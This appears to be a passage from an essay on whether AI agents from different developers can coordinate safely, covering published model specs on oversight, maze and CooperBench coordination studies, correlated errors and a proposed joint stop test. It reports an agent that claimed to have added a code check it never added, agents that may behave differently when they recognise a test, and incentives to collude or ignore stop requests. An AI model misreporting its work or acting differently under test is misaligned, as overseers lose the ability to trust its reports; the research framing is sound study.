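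Different models may apply the same written rules differently, so developers who agree on wording would still have to check how their agents apply them.

### What developers' published rules cover

Some developers publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released its current one in January 2026, and OpenAI last updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. These documents mainly cover how a model should relate to its developer and the people it works for, but parts of them affect how the model would treat another company's agent.

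Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about human control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude not to undermine people with proper authority who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action, and for now ranks this above Claude's other ethical principles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section under which OpenAI's models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag signs that oversight has broken down. The models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

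This agreement is useful, but it is not a convention, because stopping when an authorised person says so is worthwhile whatever another company's agent does. Agents need a convention when they have to stop together.

Suppose one company's agent is copying customer records to a new database while another company's agent deletes the originals. A person supervising the first agent tells it to stop, and it does. The second agent has received no such instruction, so it carries on and deletes records that nobody has copied, even though each agent has obeyed its own supervisor.

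The first agent could ask the second to stop, but the second has no general duty to obey. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), text that arrives through a tool or as quoted material has no authority unless someone higher in the chain of command grants it. Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves this chain fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to instructions from its "principals", chiefly Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and their users. Another company's agent is not normally a principal.

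This caution is justified because an agent that stopped whenever a stranger told it to would be easy to sabotage. The request can still be evidence of danger. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimising harm as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and losing the records is foreseeable once the other agent has explained the problem. The second agent then has to judge whether to stop. Developers could make its response more predictable by agreeing that a stop request from any agent triggers a short pause and a check with the recipient's own supervisor. A saboteur could then cause delays but could not take control.

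#### Rules and judgement

The companies differ more in how they want their models to handle uncertainty. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflict. For less serious doubts, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic prefers Claude to weigh the considerations together, and warns that being unhelpful is never "trivially safe". If agents from the two companies faced the same doubt in a joint task, one might stop while the other looked for a way to continue.

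OpenAI and Anthropic also want their models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for its October update. Mowshowitz still sees a contrast, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character.

Judgement helps an agent in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes the agent harder for a stranger to predict. Askell and colleagues accept some loss of predictability, but they favour clear rules where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical. Safety conventions fit that description well, so a developer could adopt a fixed rule for who yields or what a stop request means without giving up its general preference for judgement.

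A published document also doesn't fully predict what an agent will do. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Knowing which company built an agent is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond.

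### Why a message channel is not enough

Two studies suggest that agents need more than a few rules in advance even if they can talk when they meet, though both studies used models that are now more than a year old.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same six-by-six maze, with about half the squares hidden from each. Between them, the agents could see the whole maze. They could write to each other in any form but had to agree on every move. A third model extracted the agreed route from their conversation.

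The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered. If the goal is *a* steps from the start and the agents end *b* steps away from it, they score

(a − b) / a

For example, agents that start eight steps from a goal and stop two steps short of it score 0.75. The score is negative if they end up further from the goal than they started.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on a maze, each working alone and with a copy of itself. A model working alone also saw the maze as two half-hidden maps, so the comparison accounted for the difficulty of combining them. Nearly all the models did worse with a partner.

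The researchers also paired models from different companies. In the next table, the model on the left sent the opening message.

| First to write | Grok 3 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 3 mini** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

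Pairs of copies of the same model, on the diagonal, score 0.67 on average. Pairs of models from different companies average 0.74, so there is no sign here that different developers' models were less compatible. The models had trouble working with any partner, including a copy of themselves.

In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The mismatch went unnoticed at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same in both systems. The agents then misread each other's accounts of where the walls were.

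The opening message often sets the convention for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together on a maze task when o3 wrote first, but 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's vague style and planned only a step or two ahead. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the scores of two weaker agents that then finished the maze without o3. A standard that required agents to begin by stating their units, coordinates and starting position could therefore help with little extra effort.

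Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols are enough on their own, because nobody can specify one for every situation in advance or force every company's agents to follow it. Both points are fair, but a protocol can be useful without covering everything. For example, the confusion over rows and columns needed only one line of agreed text to resolve.

#### Two agents working on one program

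*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination on more realistic work. In each of its 652 tasks, two coding agents must add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes merge and the combined program passes the tests for both features.

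On average, success was about 30 per cent lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone.

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If agents failed independently and at the same rate, the result for pairs would imply that each agent did its part correctly about 83 per cent of the time (√0.686). Three agents would then succeed 57 per cent of the time and four 47 per cent. The actual figures are much lower, which suggests that extra agents interfered with one another's work.

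Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without the message channel, and the success rate was not significantly different. Messages reduced clashes between edits, though. Edits clashed in 29.4 per cent of attempts when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5 per cent otherwise. But agents that had agreed who would edit which lines could still write code that didn't work together. In one case, the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

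The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the cause. In 42 per cent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise, and in 26 per cent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One agent promised to add a check to part of the program and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have known, because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

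A better message format would mainly help with the 26 per cent. For the other failures, agents need commitments that a partner can check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste in the exact interface they have written and test the combined code before declaring it finished. They also suspect that training models to distrust unverified claims makes teamwork harder. But some distrust is sensible between agents from rival companies, and checkable commitments would make it less of an obstacle.

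### The costs of uniformity

Developers who share more also risk sharing the same mistakes. Suppose two agents check each payment, and each misses a fraudulent one 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss it 10 per cent of the time. More generally, if a shared flaw makes them give the same answer in a fraction *c* of cases, and they err independently in the rest, both miss the fraud with probability

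0.1c + 0.01(1 − c)

With *c* at one half, this is 5.5 per cent, more than five times the rate for independent agents.

The maze experiment offers some evidence that different models can expose each other's errors by disagreeing. The odds of any disagreement were 40 per cent lower between copies of one model than between different models. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its map and claimed that a clear square was a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that this contradicted Gemini's earlier description, and Gemini corrected itself. It therefore makes sense for developers to share rules about which agent yields or what a stop request means, but to use different methods to detect danger.

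New versions of written rules create another problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one. According to Mowshowitz, the October version lets users override OpenAI's guidance on controlling side effects, previously a fixed rule. He cites an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference, but a company whose agents relied on the old rule would want to know about the change. New models can also behave differently without any change in the text, as when GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal in Cat and Dog far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

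Even an agreed change can cause trouble if companies adopt it at different times. If two companies each adopt the change on a random day within the same 30-day period, their agents will follow different versions for 10 days on average. A fixed changeover date would avoid this. Otherwise, agents would need to tell each other which version they use.

Companies also have a reason to break some rules. An agent that ignores warnings may finish more tasks than one that stops, whereas nobody gains by driving on the wrong side of the road. Tewolde argues that a platform can't assume that every company will give its agents the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to accept a lower payoff will survive pressure to perform. He links such conflicts of interest to risks including exploitation, collusion and escalation, citing the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and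 colleagues. A rule that companies are tempted to break needs monitoring and penalties as well as clear wording.

Competition law may make companies wary of agreeing on shared rules, because customers or regulators could challenge an agreement among rivals. Agreeing on what a stop request means would restrict competition far less than agreeing on the pace of development. But rivals can use shared rules to harm customers, as do the firms in Lewis's example that follow one another's prices. An open standards process that includes customers and regulators would make such misuse harder to hide.

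### A test across developers

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether agents from different developers stop together, refuse an unsafe joint plan, or hand a decision to a person in compatible ways. Davidson and colleagues mixed agents from different developers but measured how well they solved mazes. Vaid measured rule-breaking, but mostly among agents running the same model. GT-HarmBench used high-stakes scenarios, but each model played with a copy of itself.

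Testing each company's agents separately would not fill the gap. Suppose two agents each stop in 95 per cent of dangerous situations. If they fail in the same situations, one never keeps working while the other stops. If they fail in entirely different situations, this happens 10 per cent of the time. Separate tests would give the same results in both cases, and would not measure any effect the agents have on each other.

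A direct test could have five steps:

1. Each developer submits a fixed version of its agent, with the instructions and software that its customers use. Developers don't see the scenarios or one another's agents.
2. The agents work in pairs on realistic tasks. In some, a person tells only one agent to stop. In others, the quickest joint plan is unsafe, or the agents reach a decision that requires human approval.
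3. Testers pair each agent with a copy of itself, with another version from the same developer, and with other developers' agents. They swap the roles and vary which agent acts first.
4. The pairs repeat the tasks under four conditions: with nothing shared, with a short principle, with a full written convention, and with a message channel.
5. Testers change names, the order of options and the language in some runs, to see whether a match depends on the wording.

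The condition with nothing shared would measure unaided convergence, and the others would show how much each kind of help adds. Comparing training methods would require a separate experiment because developers would have to retrain their agents.

Testers should report separate rates for harm, deadlock, unnecessary stops and unfinished work. Otherwise, two agents that refuse every task could look perfectly compatible. The tasks should also include people outside the pair who might get hurt. Testers should publish the result for the worst pair alongside the average.

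Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If a pair of agents caused harm in 1 per cent of meetings, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 meetings without causing any. So 300 meetings without harm suggest only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. To suggest a rate below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 such meetings.

With six developers, there are 15 pairs, or 30 arrangements once the roles are swapped. Running 300 meetings for each arrangement in three kinds of situation and four conditions would take

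30 × 300 × 3 × 4 = 108,000 meetings

This test is large but feasible. The CoopEval experiments that Tewolde describes produced more than 50,000 decisions, although each was much simpler than a realistic task. Testers could start with fewer meetings and add more for the pairs that seem most likely to clash.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI now tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless told otherwise. Testers could check whether agents do this by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs that it is artificial.

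Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each system meant to help agents cooperate, listing its requirements, guarantees, test results and known safety failures. A card for a shared stopping rule could list which agent versions passed a test together and the date of that test. When a developer released a new version, the card would show which pairs needed testing again.
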